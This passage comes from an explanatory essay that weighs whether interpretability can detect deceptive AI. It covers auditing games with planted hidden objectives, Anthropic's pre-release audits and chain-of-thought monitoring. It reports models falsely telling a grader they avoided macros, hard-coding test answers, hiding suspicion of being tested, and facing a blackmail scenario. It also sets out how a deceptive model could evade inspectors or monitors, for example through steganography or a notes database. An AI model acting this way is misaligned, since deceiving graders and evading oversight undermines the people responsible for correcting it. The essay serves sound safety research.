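Segerie quotes the 86 per cent as a sign of how hard the work is even on a toy model. The percentages measure how well the researchers had explained two heads, not the whole model. They are shares of the increase in loss when the researchers scrambled those two heads completely. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word fragment. On text where induction was likely to help, scrambling the heads raised it by 0.053, from 0.160 to 0.213.

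The last two rows of the table also show why such a percentage means little without some measure of how specific the explanation is. The researchers preferred the explanation that scored 86 per cent to the one that scored 91 because its claims were more specific. An explanation with no claims scores 100 per cent, since there is nothing to replace.

### Greenblatt's standard

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, proposed such a measure in his comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He thought that mechanistic interpretability probably had to succeed very ambitiously to be useful at all, because simpler methods that start from a model's overall behaviour had a clearer route to usefulness. Ambitious success, as he defined it, would mean that researchers could divide a model into parts and understand almost any part chosen at random well enough to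 account for 90 per cent of the "bits of optimization" that training put into it. They could then combine these explanations into an overall understanding and use it to answer questions. Choosing parts at random prevents cherry-picking, which he considered extreme in existing work.

Greenblatt suggested that, roughly, people who understood 90 per cent of a model should be able to build one that performs as well as the original would have with 90 per cent of its training compute. This is far more demanding than explaining 90 per cent of the loss, because early training brings large improvements with little compute, while the later, smaller improvements take most of it.

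To estimate the size of the effect with round numbers, suppose that loss is proportional to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is training compute, and that replacing the part under study with something useless doubles the loss. If an explanation recovers a share *s* of that increase, the loss is *2 − s* times the original. A model trained with a fraction *(2 − s)*^(−20) of the compute would have the same loss.

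| Share of the loss explained | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 15% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 90% |

The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but they are consistent with Greenblatt's estimate that his standard requires explaining well above 99 per cent of the loss. He gave the example of work on curve detectors, neurons in an image classifier that respond to curved lines. That work had explained about 50 per cent of the loss, which he thought probably amounted to well under 10 per cent of the bits.

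He also estimated how long a full explanation would be. Human concepts allow some compression, but he doubted that an explanation could be more than 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, counted at one bit each, that leaves a billion bits. At ten bits per word, the explanation would be 100 million words long, or 200,000 pages. He called this a minimum. Developers commonly store 16 bits per parameter, which would raise the estimate to 1.6 billion words.

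One person could read a hundred million words in a little over three years of full-time work, and an AI system could do so much faster, so the length alone does not make the project hopeless. Greenblatt worried more about quality, because people's explanations typically performed worse than a far smaller model would, even on examples the researchers had picked. He said that decent results on randomly chosen parts would bring the field much closer to success, even if they took enormous labour. In December 2023, after the first SAE results, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* recorded that dictionary learning had made him more hopeful, but that he still thought current work explained too little of models' performance.

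Someone who expects partial understanding to be useful can accept Greenblatt's arithmetic but reject his standard. Rohin Shah, commenting on the same post, thought researchers had learned some general facts from circuit studies, such as that a model often runs several algorithms of different strengths for one task. But he too had become less excited about working out circuits by hand for such tasks.

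### Does anyone need the lowest level?

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, was considering interpretability work and read Segerie's post to see whether it would dissuade him, which it mostly didn't. He agreed that enumerative safety, at least in the version Segerie attacked, was a bad plan. He thought much of the rest amounted to a complaint that existing work was unimpressive, and he answered, "We can just do better work." This is a fair reply to a claim of impossibility, but it gives no reason to expect the better work to arrive in time.

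In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* (January 2025), Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who studies neural networks, agreed that understanding a model down to the last neuron is unlikely and added that it isn't even desirable. Engineers can work out whether a bridge will stand without knowing how the atoms in its steel vibrate, because the small-scale details affect the bridge only through a few large-scale quantities such as heat and strain. Physicists call this separation of scales. He suggested that neural networks may have it too, with induction heads and name circuits at a low level and grammatical parsing or the encoding of a chess position at a higher level.

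Deception would be a high-level behaviour. If only a handful of high-level behaviours are active each time the model writes a word, a monitor could check all of them with little compute and ignore the lower-level details. This partly answers Segerie's argument about the gun, because the monitor would check for the whole behaviour rather than for a suspicious part. But the high-level behaviour has to stay separate from the low-level details in the cases that matter. In a bridge, this separation breaks down at a crack, where a tiny flaw can grow until the whole structure fails. A rare trigger might have the same effect in a model.

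Vaintrob did not claim that any of this was likely, and he would not put his own stories above 50 per cent. He took Segerie to be saying that interpretability would fail to help in the vast majority of possible futures, and he reasoned that one concrete story with a realistic chance of being true would refute that. He found the criticism about time most persuasive, and thought it very likely that strange and powerful AI would arrive before even rough tools for tracking deception from the inside. His argument supports doing some interpretability research but, as he said, does not rank it above other work.

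Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a similar point about scale but drew a much more critical conclusion. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compared AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following every molecule. They recommended starting with patterns of activity across many neurons and devoting fewer resources to working up from individual components. They noted that a model often behaves much the same after researchers delete entire layers, so its individual components may explain little.

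Hendrycks and Hiscott were replying in part to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had called for the equivalent of an MRI scanner for AI, precise enough to reveal a model's inner workings fully. Amodei thought recent breakthroughs had given the field a real chance of building one. Hendrycks and Hiscott pointed out that an actual MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active and cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. They read the comparison as support for the top-down approach.

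They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a leading model, which takes up terabytes, to a paragraph. Surely nobody could, but few researchers are trying to. Reducing a terabyte to a kilobyte is compression by a factor of a billion, while Greenblatt's demanding standard assumes a factor of a thousand. Their point about exceptions is better. Models need much of their complexity for unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and a short explanation drops those cases first. Many of the risks are in those cases, so an explanation that covers 99 per cent of what a model does could still omit everything a safety team needs to know.

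They also argue from the field's record. In 2021 researchers found a convincing pattern in sentences that strongly activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months studying a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the parts they identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests, and DeepMind gave them lower priority. These are real failures, but the list also includes methods for highlighting the important parts of an image, which are not attempts at reverse engineering. Hendrycks also helped develop the top-down method they recommend, so they are not neutral judges.

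Defenders of the bottom-up approach think it gives better evidence when outward behaviour fits several explanations. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares partial methods to debugging a program by having it print messages, each of which gives a small and possibly misleading hint. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which shows what the program is actually doing. The essay counts increasingly simple and faithful circuits as progress towards full understanding.

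### Bushnaq's bet on different parts

Lucius Bushnaq, then an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, gave the most detailed defence of reverse engineering in a public debate with Segerie on 23 September 2023. In the transcript, *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, he conceded that most published interpretability research was very bad and of basically no practical use. He could think of only one network that anyone had properly reverse-engineered, a small one Nanda had studied that does modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock). He thought the field was failing because it was working with the wrong parts.

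Suppose someone records the state of every transistor in a laptop and wants to know what the laptop is running. The sensible approach is to translate those states back into program code, where the web browser and the operating system can be studied separately. Bushnaq thought that explaining a network by its neurons or attention heads was the same mistake as asking which transistor belongs to the browser. On this view, the circuit for Mary and John is untidy because attention heads are the wrong units, and the model itself may be simpler than the diagram.

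Bushnaq argued that a simpler description should exist because networks work on data they weren't trained on. A polynomial with 175 billion coefficients, fitted to GPT-3's training text, would fail on new sentences because it would be little more than a lookup table. GPT-3 has the same number of parameters but can handle new sentences, so it must have learned something with a shorter description than its list of weights.

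Statisticians express a similar idea with the Bayesian information criterion,

*k ln n − 2 ln L*,

where *k* is the number of parameters, *n* the number of data points and *L* the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. Lower scores are better, so each extra parameter has to earn its place by improving the fit. Neural networks do much better on new data than the formula suggests they should. Bushnaq's explanation comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the parameters produce identical behaviour. If the best settings form a line and not a single point, the model is effectively one parameter simpler, and if they form a plane it is two parameters simpler. In a large network the reduction can be massive.

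Segerie called this one of the best arguments he had heard for the feasibility of interpretability, but noted that people may not be able to understand a description just because it is short. Some knowledge, such as the endgames that chess players memorise, may not compress at all. Bushnaq replied that memorised facts are the easy part, because researchers can treat them as a database and study how the rest of the model looks things up. In 2025, when Vaintrob relied on the measurements behind the theory, a commenter objected that the results for large models came from simplified, linear networks, and that results for deeper ordinary networks were promising but not yet robust.

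They also disagreed about whether people should reverse-engineer existing models or write understandable ones from scratch. Segerie compared GPT-4 to a huge codebase with a bug in a module that nobody understands well, where rewriting the module may be safer than patching it. He suggested using language models to help write the new code. Bushnaq replied that people had tried and failed for decades to program language ability by hand, and that an AI able to do it would be smart enough to be dangerous. Segerie thought using AI to reverse-engineer GPT-4 would run into the same problem. The debate ended without agreement, partly because Bushnaq would not describe his methods in public for fear of helping people build more powerful AI, and Segerie found it hard to believe in good research he couldn't see.

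They nearly agreed about the gun, however. Bushnaq expected to find general skills for dealing with people, which a model could use to lie if that served its goals, rather than a component specifically for lying. He hoped that studying real networks would help researchers define a goal mathematically and work out how to write a safe one. This is a much longer route to safety than checking a list, but the objection that no feature is dangerous in itself doesn't rule it out.

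Bushnaq has since published a method. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide up a model's weights instead of its activations. They write each table of weights *W* as a sum of very simple pieces,

*W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …*,

in which each piece responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. There can be more pieces than the table has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Training looks for pieces such that the model needs only a few of them for any given input. The rest should be removable, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.

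To enforce this, an adversary searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. This test is stricter than removing pieces at random, and it guards against the problem of backup heads, where a part seems unnecessary only because another can stand in for it. An explanation is also less likely to score well by luck.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The pieces they found in its attention layers typically extend across several heads, which is consistent with Bushnaq's argument about units. Two of them together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The pieces were about as easy to interpret as those from methods based on activations, suffered less from splitting, and gave a better balance between copying the model faithfully and keeping the list of pieces short. The researchers also used what they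 had learned to edit the part of the model that predicts emotions by hand, and the model changed as they expected. This result passes one of Casper's tests for an explanation, though the model is about 15,000 times smaller than the one in Greenblatt's arithmetic.

Later in 2026, *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao and Pruinelli, 2026) applied the approach to a model of more practical size, decomposing weights in the roughly eight-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B. It tied each piece of the weights to the features that the piece reads from the activations or writes into them, which narrows down the many possible ways of dividing the weights. As a test, it recovered mechanisms behind the choice between Mary and John. The test is a useful check on the method because the results could be compared with the 2022 circuit. For the same reason, by Casper's standard, it is weak evidence that the method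 would find a mechanism nobody had already guessed.

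## Can interpretability catch a model that hides its aims?

Finding one incriminating part of a model could be enough to catch deception, without a complete list of the model's parts, but Segerie still considered auditing for deception out of reach. He did not see how studying circuits like the one for Mary and John would reveal a model's hidden aims. He wrote that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, its researchers would most likely have used ordinary prompting. Since then, researchers have planted hidden aims in models and measured which methods find them, and Anthropic has used interpretability to audit commercial models before release.

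### Eight levels of transparency

Segerie took much of his evidence from Evan Hubinger, one of interpretability's strongest supporters. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Hubinger wrote that he could feel good about humanity's chances only if people had powerful tools for seeing what models do during training. He then divided progress toward such tools into eight levels.

| Level | What the tools would let people do | Use against a deceptive model |
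|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand individual parts of a model | None guaranteed |
| 2 | Understand why those parts developed in training | None guaranteed |
| 3 | Train on the tools' readings of a part without making them false | None guaranteed |
| 4 | Check whether a property exists anywhere in a model | None guaranteed |
| 5 | Understand why that property developed | None guaranteed |
| 6 | Reliably train such properties in or out | Could rule out something deception requires |
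| 7 | Detect deception as it develops | Finds it |
| 8 | Train the deception away | Removes it |

The big step is between levels 3 and 4. Up to level 3, researchers choose a part of the model and explain it, as they did with induction heads. From level 4 on, they have to make claims about the whole model, such as "nothing in here is planning to deceive us", and one misread part can make such a claim false.

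In 2023, Segerie put the field at level 2 and said it had already had negative results at level 4. A year earlier, Hubinger had seen meaningful progress at level 2 and essentially none at level 3. Hubinger did not expect researchers to finish one level before starting the next, and he recommended starting on level 4 immediately, with games in which one team hides a flaw and another looks for it.

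Levels 7 and 8 are much harder because the tools face a more intelligent opponent. At level 6 they only have to withstand gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small, simple steps, but at level 7 they have to withstand a model that may be as intelligent as its inspectors. Hubinger guessed that people could learn to fool any lie detector that today's neuroscience could build by reasoning about how it worked. Even without knowing how its weights encode its thoughts, a model might do something similar by resolving to behave well until something very strange happened.

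Hubinger hoped that level 6 could also help combat deception, but Segerie's summary lists only levels 7 and 8 as offering any means of doing so. Developers at level 6 could not see deception itself, but they might be able to rule out long-range planning. A deceptive model has to care about what happens after training, so a model that never plans far ahead should have no reason to deceive. This works only if deception requires long-range planning, and Hubinger noted that a model with a short horizon might still cooperate with later versions of itself.

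Hubinger also objected, in a comment on the critique, that Segerie had quoted him on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability but had left out his view that the other methods were even harder. Hubinger's scale therefore supports the claim that interpretability was far from detecting deception in 2023, but not the claim that another method would do better.

### What an inspector could miss

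A deceptive model might have no deceptive thoughts for an inspector to find. Hubinger made this argument too, and Segerie quoted it at length. The model may behave well near its overseers because it has concluded that this is generally a good way to gain influence, without planning how to use it. If it has never had a chance to seize power, it need not have thought about one, just as a robot that cleans a factory doesn't need a plan for being in a jungle. A tool that reads the model's current activations could then find nothing wrong. Inspectors could try to prompt such thoughts by staging a chance to seize power, but the model would have to believe the chance was real.

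Some of the reasoning may also take place outside the network, as with the AI that follows a recipe book. Many AI agents keep notes or consult a database, and Hubinger imagined a deceptive model that uses a database to store its decision to behave well. Its weights would contain only the tendency to consult the database. This is a serious problem for someone who inspects only the network, but an auditor can also read the database, which may be easier than reading activations if the model writes in plain language.

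Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the risks of advanced AI for decades, raised a different problem: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." As with the penalty on the bridge probe, training against a tool can leave only the thoughts that the tool cannot detect. Repeated auditing can have the same effect. Suppose a tool catches nine deceptive models in ten, and a developer's training method produces a deceptive model every time. If the developer discards each model that fails and trains another, the model that eventually passes, after ten attempts on average, will be deceptive. If the method instead produced a deceptive model at random one time in ten, about one in 90 of the models that passed would be deceptive.

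The example also explains why Charlie Steiner doubts auditing. Steiner wrote that training a second model after a failed audit is not like flipping a coin again, because the same method will tend to produce the same fault. The developer has to understand the fault well enough to change the method. Rohin Shah's worry about less careful competitors also concerns what people do after an audit, so better detection alone would not resolve either concern. A convincing demonstration of deception could still help if it persuaded competitors that their own models might have the same fault.

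Vaintrob, the mathematician who compared neural networks to bridges, accepted that a large network could in principle hide deceptive behaviour as securely as good encryption hides a message, so that no inspector could find it by studying the weights. But he doubted that training produces networks like that. No general method can prove how every possible program will behave, yet engineers prove important properties of real programs, including versions of the Linux kernel. Vaintrob argued that the networks found by training are a special class, just as the programs people write are.

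Vaintrob added that almost all AI safety experts would expect a friendly, very advanced AI with access to the training process to be able to guarantee the safety of a much smaller model. If so, adequate methods exist, and the remaining question is whether people will find them before building models that need them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks detection is impossible, but it is less reassuring about timing, which Vaintrob himself was pessimistic about. It also assumes that nothing in training rewards concealment, while Yudkowsky's argument is about cases where training does reward it.

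### Finding a planted flaw

In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives a model a known flaw and others try to identify it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a prominent one in 2025, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how its makers planted this aim. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

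Auditors could easily notice that the model added chocolate, but to win they had to discover why. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed, and people can't play again once they know the answer.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic therefore gave the game to AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), they report that a single agent won 13 per cent of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When they ran many agents in parallel and pooled the findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Four independent attempts, each with a 13 per cent chance of winning, would have a 43 per cent chance of at least one win, so much of the improvement may have come from trying more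 often. The researchers also used the game while developing the agents, which could have inflated both figures.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that interpretability tools and a search engine for the model's training data were key to winning. But the agents succeeded only with an SAE trained on the same data as the model organism, including the documents about the invented study. They failed with an SAE trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the SAE may have worked as a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents. This could still be useful to developers, who have their own training data, but much less so if the relevant documents were very rare or if a model had developed its aim without reading about it.

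A result from one hidden objective is also weak evidence about others. AuditBench has 56 models, made by planting 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess. For half of each group, they used a harsher method that also penalised confessions directly. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt.

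| Tools given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes the openings of many of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Interpretability tools helped with the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing. The five tools that use a model's internals averaged 46.9 per cent on this group, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. The same tools did three or four percentage points worse than chat on models that had received the harsher training. The honesty vector made models confess to faults they didn't have,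 and the agent wasted time following these up.

SAEs helped little with any group as a whole, but they did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of laws regulating AI, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with an SAE, which showed it features about AI governance and criticism of government, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

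These results fit Segerie's prediction that prompting would find deception first, but the test favours prompting in one respect. Many of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, but a deceptively aligned model's aims would not. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier auditing game, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which outputs alone were not enough to identify deliberately underperforming models.

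The scores also depend on the investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. One model hard-coded a test's expected answers into its programs instead of solving the problem. An SAE gave the agent an excellent clue, features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have understood the clue. The hardest models would still be a problem, because no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points on those that had learned from conversations and received the harsher training.

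### Reading activations as text

An agent that receives an SAE's output has to work out what a list of active features means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to avoid this step with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary sentences. Each one uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it, *z*. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

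*‖h − R(z)‖²*,

where *R(z)* is the rebuilt activation. A description that leaves out something important should lead to a bad copy. The versions built for three Claude models explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance, on the same scale as the figures for SAEs.

The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, in which a sentence about carrots carried information about something else. To discourage this, the researchers started both copies on summaries written by Claude and penalised the writer for drifting too far. They also tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The rebuilt activations became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the words.

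The descriptions contain many false statements. One, produced from a text about Korean historical records, mentioned a chronicle that the text never named. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several nearby words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure this by comparing the descriptions with the text. They have no such check for claims about what a model is thinking, and the language model that writes the descriptions may add a plausible guess that was never in the activation. The researchers recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and then testing these by other means.

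Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a rerun of the auditing game with the new tool and an SAE, both trained on general text that did not include the documents about the invented study. Without access to the model's training data, the agent found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it had the new tool, and in less than 3 per cent without it, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful attempt, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read a description that linked the choice to known biases of reward models. SAEs had features for chocolate in recipes, but none that connected the model's odd habits to a common cause.

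This is better evidence for interpretability than the earlier successes, because the agent no longer depended on finding the incriminating documents. The agent still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The researchers also applied the tool at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for the biases, an advantage that auditors of an ordinary model would lack. At a later layer, descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it usually found the Oxford study almost at once, and the new tool distracted it more than it helped.

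### Finding a flaw that nobody planted

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues showing that narrow training of this kind changes a small part of a model's internal representations in ways that are easy to interpret. A flaw that developed over all of training might be more spread out. On the other hand, the makers of a model organism train it to hide its flaw, and many models with natural flaws have had no such training.

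Some faults are partway between planted and natural. Training a model on one narrow task can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which Sheshadri and colleagues cite as an example of SAEs exposing features linked to problematic behaviour. Such a feature would be most useful if it became more active before the model's answers showed any misbehaviour.

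Anthropic has looked for natural faults in its own models, using natural language autoencoders in the 2026 audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the findings went into the system cards, the reports that the company publishes on new models. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In the case of Russian, for example, the autoencoders' descriptions showed that the model had classed the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote a word of the language. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The fault was harmless compared with deception, but the audit identified a cause that developers could fix, which Steiner thought would be difficult.

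Another case looked more like deception. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the calculator. A second technique, which traces how SAE features influence an output, supported this account. The descriptions referred to deception only as the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone, which the outputs alone would not have shown.

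Mythos Preview came closer to hiding an aim. During training, it was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, in one task. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Nothing it wrote explained why, but the tool's descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead the grader. A careful reader of the program could have spotted both the macro and the false statement, but the tool added evidence about the motive.

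The most extensive results concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one case, the model declined to do so and never mentioned suspecting a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found signs of such suspicion 16 per cent of the time, although the model never voiced it. The figure was 26 per cent on a well-known coding benchmark and below 1 per cent in real conversations with users.

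Nobody can observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measurements moved in the expected direction. Measured awareness fell or stayed level when the researchers made the tests more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards thinking it was in a test and fell when they steered it away. The researchers sampled 50 points in each response and counted the response if any of them showed awareness, so the percentages don't estimate how often the model believed it was in a test. In the blackmail test, this method found less awareness than the model expressed openly, partly because the sample often missed the relevant passage.

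These findings answer Segerie's complaint that he couldn't see how anyone would audit a model like GPT-4 from the inside. Anthropic now audits its models this way, and has learned things that matter for judging its safety tests. But it found unspoken suspicions and a small trick to get a better grade, not the lasting secret aim that defines deceptive alignment. The models may have had no such aim, or the tools may have missed it.

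A separate blind test of Anthropic's audits used an easier case, in which the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe an auditor who worked with an AI agent and correctly identified three models trained to sabotage the company, without accusing two harmless ones. Because the saboteurs lacked training in concealment, Treutlein and colleagues claim only that their audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was sabotaging Anthropic openly.

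### Showing that there is nothing to find

When an auditor finds something, other people can check it by looking for the faulty training examples, or by editing the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes. So a tool that usually misses problems can still be useful when it finds one. But a clean result is weak evidence of safety unless the audit is likely to catch a real problem. Suppose that one model in ten is deceptive and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If it catches 15 per cent of deceptive models, a model that passes still has an 8.6 per cent chance of being deceptive. If it catches 99.9 per cent, the chance falls to about 1 in 9,000.

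Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, argued that interpretability is unlikely to reach that second kind of reliability for superintelligent systems. He had once held the view he was criticising. It holds that developers must look inside a clever AI to be sure, because it can say whatever they want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Nanda agreed that outputs can mislead, but he objected that people who make this argument demand certainty from behavioural tests and then overlook equally deep problems with interpretability.

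Nanda gave several reasons for thinking that even much better tools would fall short. Current techniques make errors, partly because of superposition, and researchers have no ground truth to check an interpretation against. The hardest problem is proving a negative. Researchers can gather evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but they may find no circuit for deception, and he asked, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" He did not know whether they would need to understand 90 or 99.99 per cent of a model.

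One commenter proposed that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations covered perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts they were about. The proposal might also fail because an SAE's copy of an activation contains exact numerical values, which could carry information that the labels on its features do not describe. A model rebuilt from such copies might therefore reproduce the original model's deception.

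Testing audits on planted flaws can't easily provide the missing confidence either. Nanda suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. To be 95 per cent confident that an audit misses no more than one flaw in a thousand, researchers would have to test it on about 3,000 independent planted flaws and find them all. AuditBench has 14 behaviours, and the best tool misses more than 40 per cent of the time. Even a perfect record would be evidence only about natural flaws that resemble the planted ones, and a model much more intelligent than today's models might hide its aims in ways nobody had thought to plant.

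Nanda was less sure about the distant future. He could not predict what huge numbers of AI systems working as researchers might achieve, and thought it reasonably likely that they would exist before superintelligence. They could, for instance, inspect every feature in an SAE in detail. This would remove one practical obstacle, the shortage of human labour, but developers would have to trust the AI systems that did the inspecting.

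He still thought interpretability could be valuable as one of many imperfect safeguards that developers should combine, because its mistakes should differ from those of behavioural tests. He thought it might also help with powerful systems that are not yet superintelligent, which he expected to be much easier to evaluate and control. Even for those systems, he wrote, interpretability was probably not his first choice, and monitoring a model's written chain of thought looked like an easier place to start.

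## Do cheaper methods do the same job?

Nanda's advice to start with a model's written reasoning is close to what Segerie recommended in 2023. Segerie's most frequent objection to the theories on Nanda's list is that interpretability is redundant. This is also his easiest objection to test, because researchers can give two methods the same job and compare the results. Several groups have done so since the start of 2025.

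### Catching deception from the outside

Most of the alternative ways Segerie proposed to detect deception do not require looking inside the model. The simplest is prompting. In one example he quoted, a tester tells the model that DeepMind has built flawless transparency tools and that a deceptive model can win a prize by confessing before the tools expose it. Testers could also ask related questions and look for inconsistent answers, have AI systems check one another, or watch for the conditions that deceptive alignment requires, such as long-term goals. He cited *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) to show how strong outside methods could be. The paper bypassed the safety training of leading chatbots without interpreting the models' internals. Segerie suspected that the AI safety community would have been far more excited if interpretability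 researchers had done the same.

He also recommended model organisms, but these are a poor substitute for interpretability. Training a model to be deceptive can teach researchers how deception develops and whether further training removes it, but not whether some other model is deceptive. Hubinger later worked on two such projects at Anthropic and discussed them in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). Model organisms have since become the standard way to test interpretability tools, as in the auditing games.

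Segerie's main hope was chain-of-thought monitoring. The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* describes a monitor as any automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags harmful behaviour, such as sabotage, bugs planted in code or deliberately poor performance on a test. Segerie thought this would be far easier than probing a model's internals. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word fragment it writes, and he doubted that any network could plan a takeover in one step. To plan something that complicated, the first human-level systems would have to write down intermediate results and read them back, and their overseers could read them too.

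Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, had set out this idea as the translucent-thoughts hypotheses. The thoughts would be translucent, not fully transparent, because a model might still hide messages in innocent-looking text (steganography). Roger gave the hypotheses a 20 per cent chance of being true, and Segerie about 60 per cent. To raise the chance, Segerie suggested that developers restrict models to understandable English and avoid training them on text written by other models, and that governments regulate to keep AI on this path.

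The same plan included process-based training, in which developers would train models to reason only in explicit steps, so that writing out their reasoning became the default. Even then, a written step might not be the real reason for the next one, because a model writing its fifth step can use everything it has read so far. A stricter method called selection-inference forces each step to follow from the one before, so that the written argument produces the answer.

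Cognitive emulation would replace one large model like GPT-4 with a system of smaller modules, each about as capable as GPT-3, that send one another messages in plain English before the system produces any output. A deceptive plan that involved several modules would show up in the messages. Segerie thought this would make AI much easier to explain than interpretability ever could. But he also expected the system to be very hard to build, and to perform so much worse than ordinary models that developers would probably never use it. That weakens the case that cognitive emulation makes interpretability redundant, because it can't replace interpretability if nobody uses it.

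### Hubinger's objections

Hubinger replied in the post's comments. He called the post well done but mostly disagreed. He favoured studying deception by other means, but pointed out that studying it is different from discouraging it, and he thought developers would need to do both. He considered the alternatives even harder than interpretability for that purpose. He was particularly sceptical of monitoring the chain of thought, because a model does not have to write out its deception legibly.

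He also argued that good safety evaluations would probably need interpretability. If he was right, the behavioural evaluations that Segerie offered as a substitute for interpretability in setting norms and regulating AI would still depend on it.

In 2023 neither Segerie nor Hubinger had much evidence. Segerie could cite existing practice, since people audited chatbots by talking to them. Hubinger's objections concerned more capable models that did not yet exist.

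### What a fair comparison requires

A baseline is the simpler method that a new one has to beat. In a fair comparison, both methods do the same task with the same information, and researchers work as carefully on the baseline as on their own method. The task should also be one that people would want done even if they had never heard of interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests rather than finding interpretable features.

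Segerie complained in 2023 that researchers often did not compare their methods with alternatives. For example, Burns and colleagues found a direction in language models' activations that helped predict whether a statement was true, but they did not compare their method with fine-tuning (training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour). Segerie said fine-tuning usually worked better.

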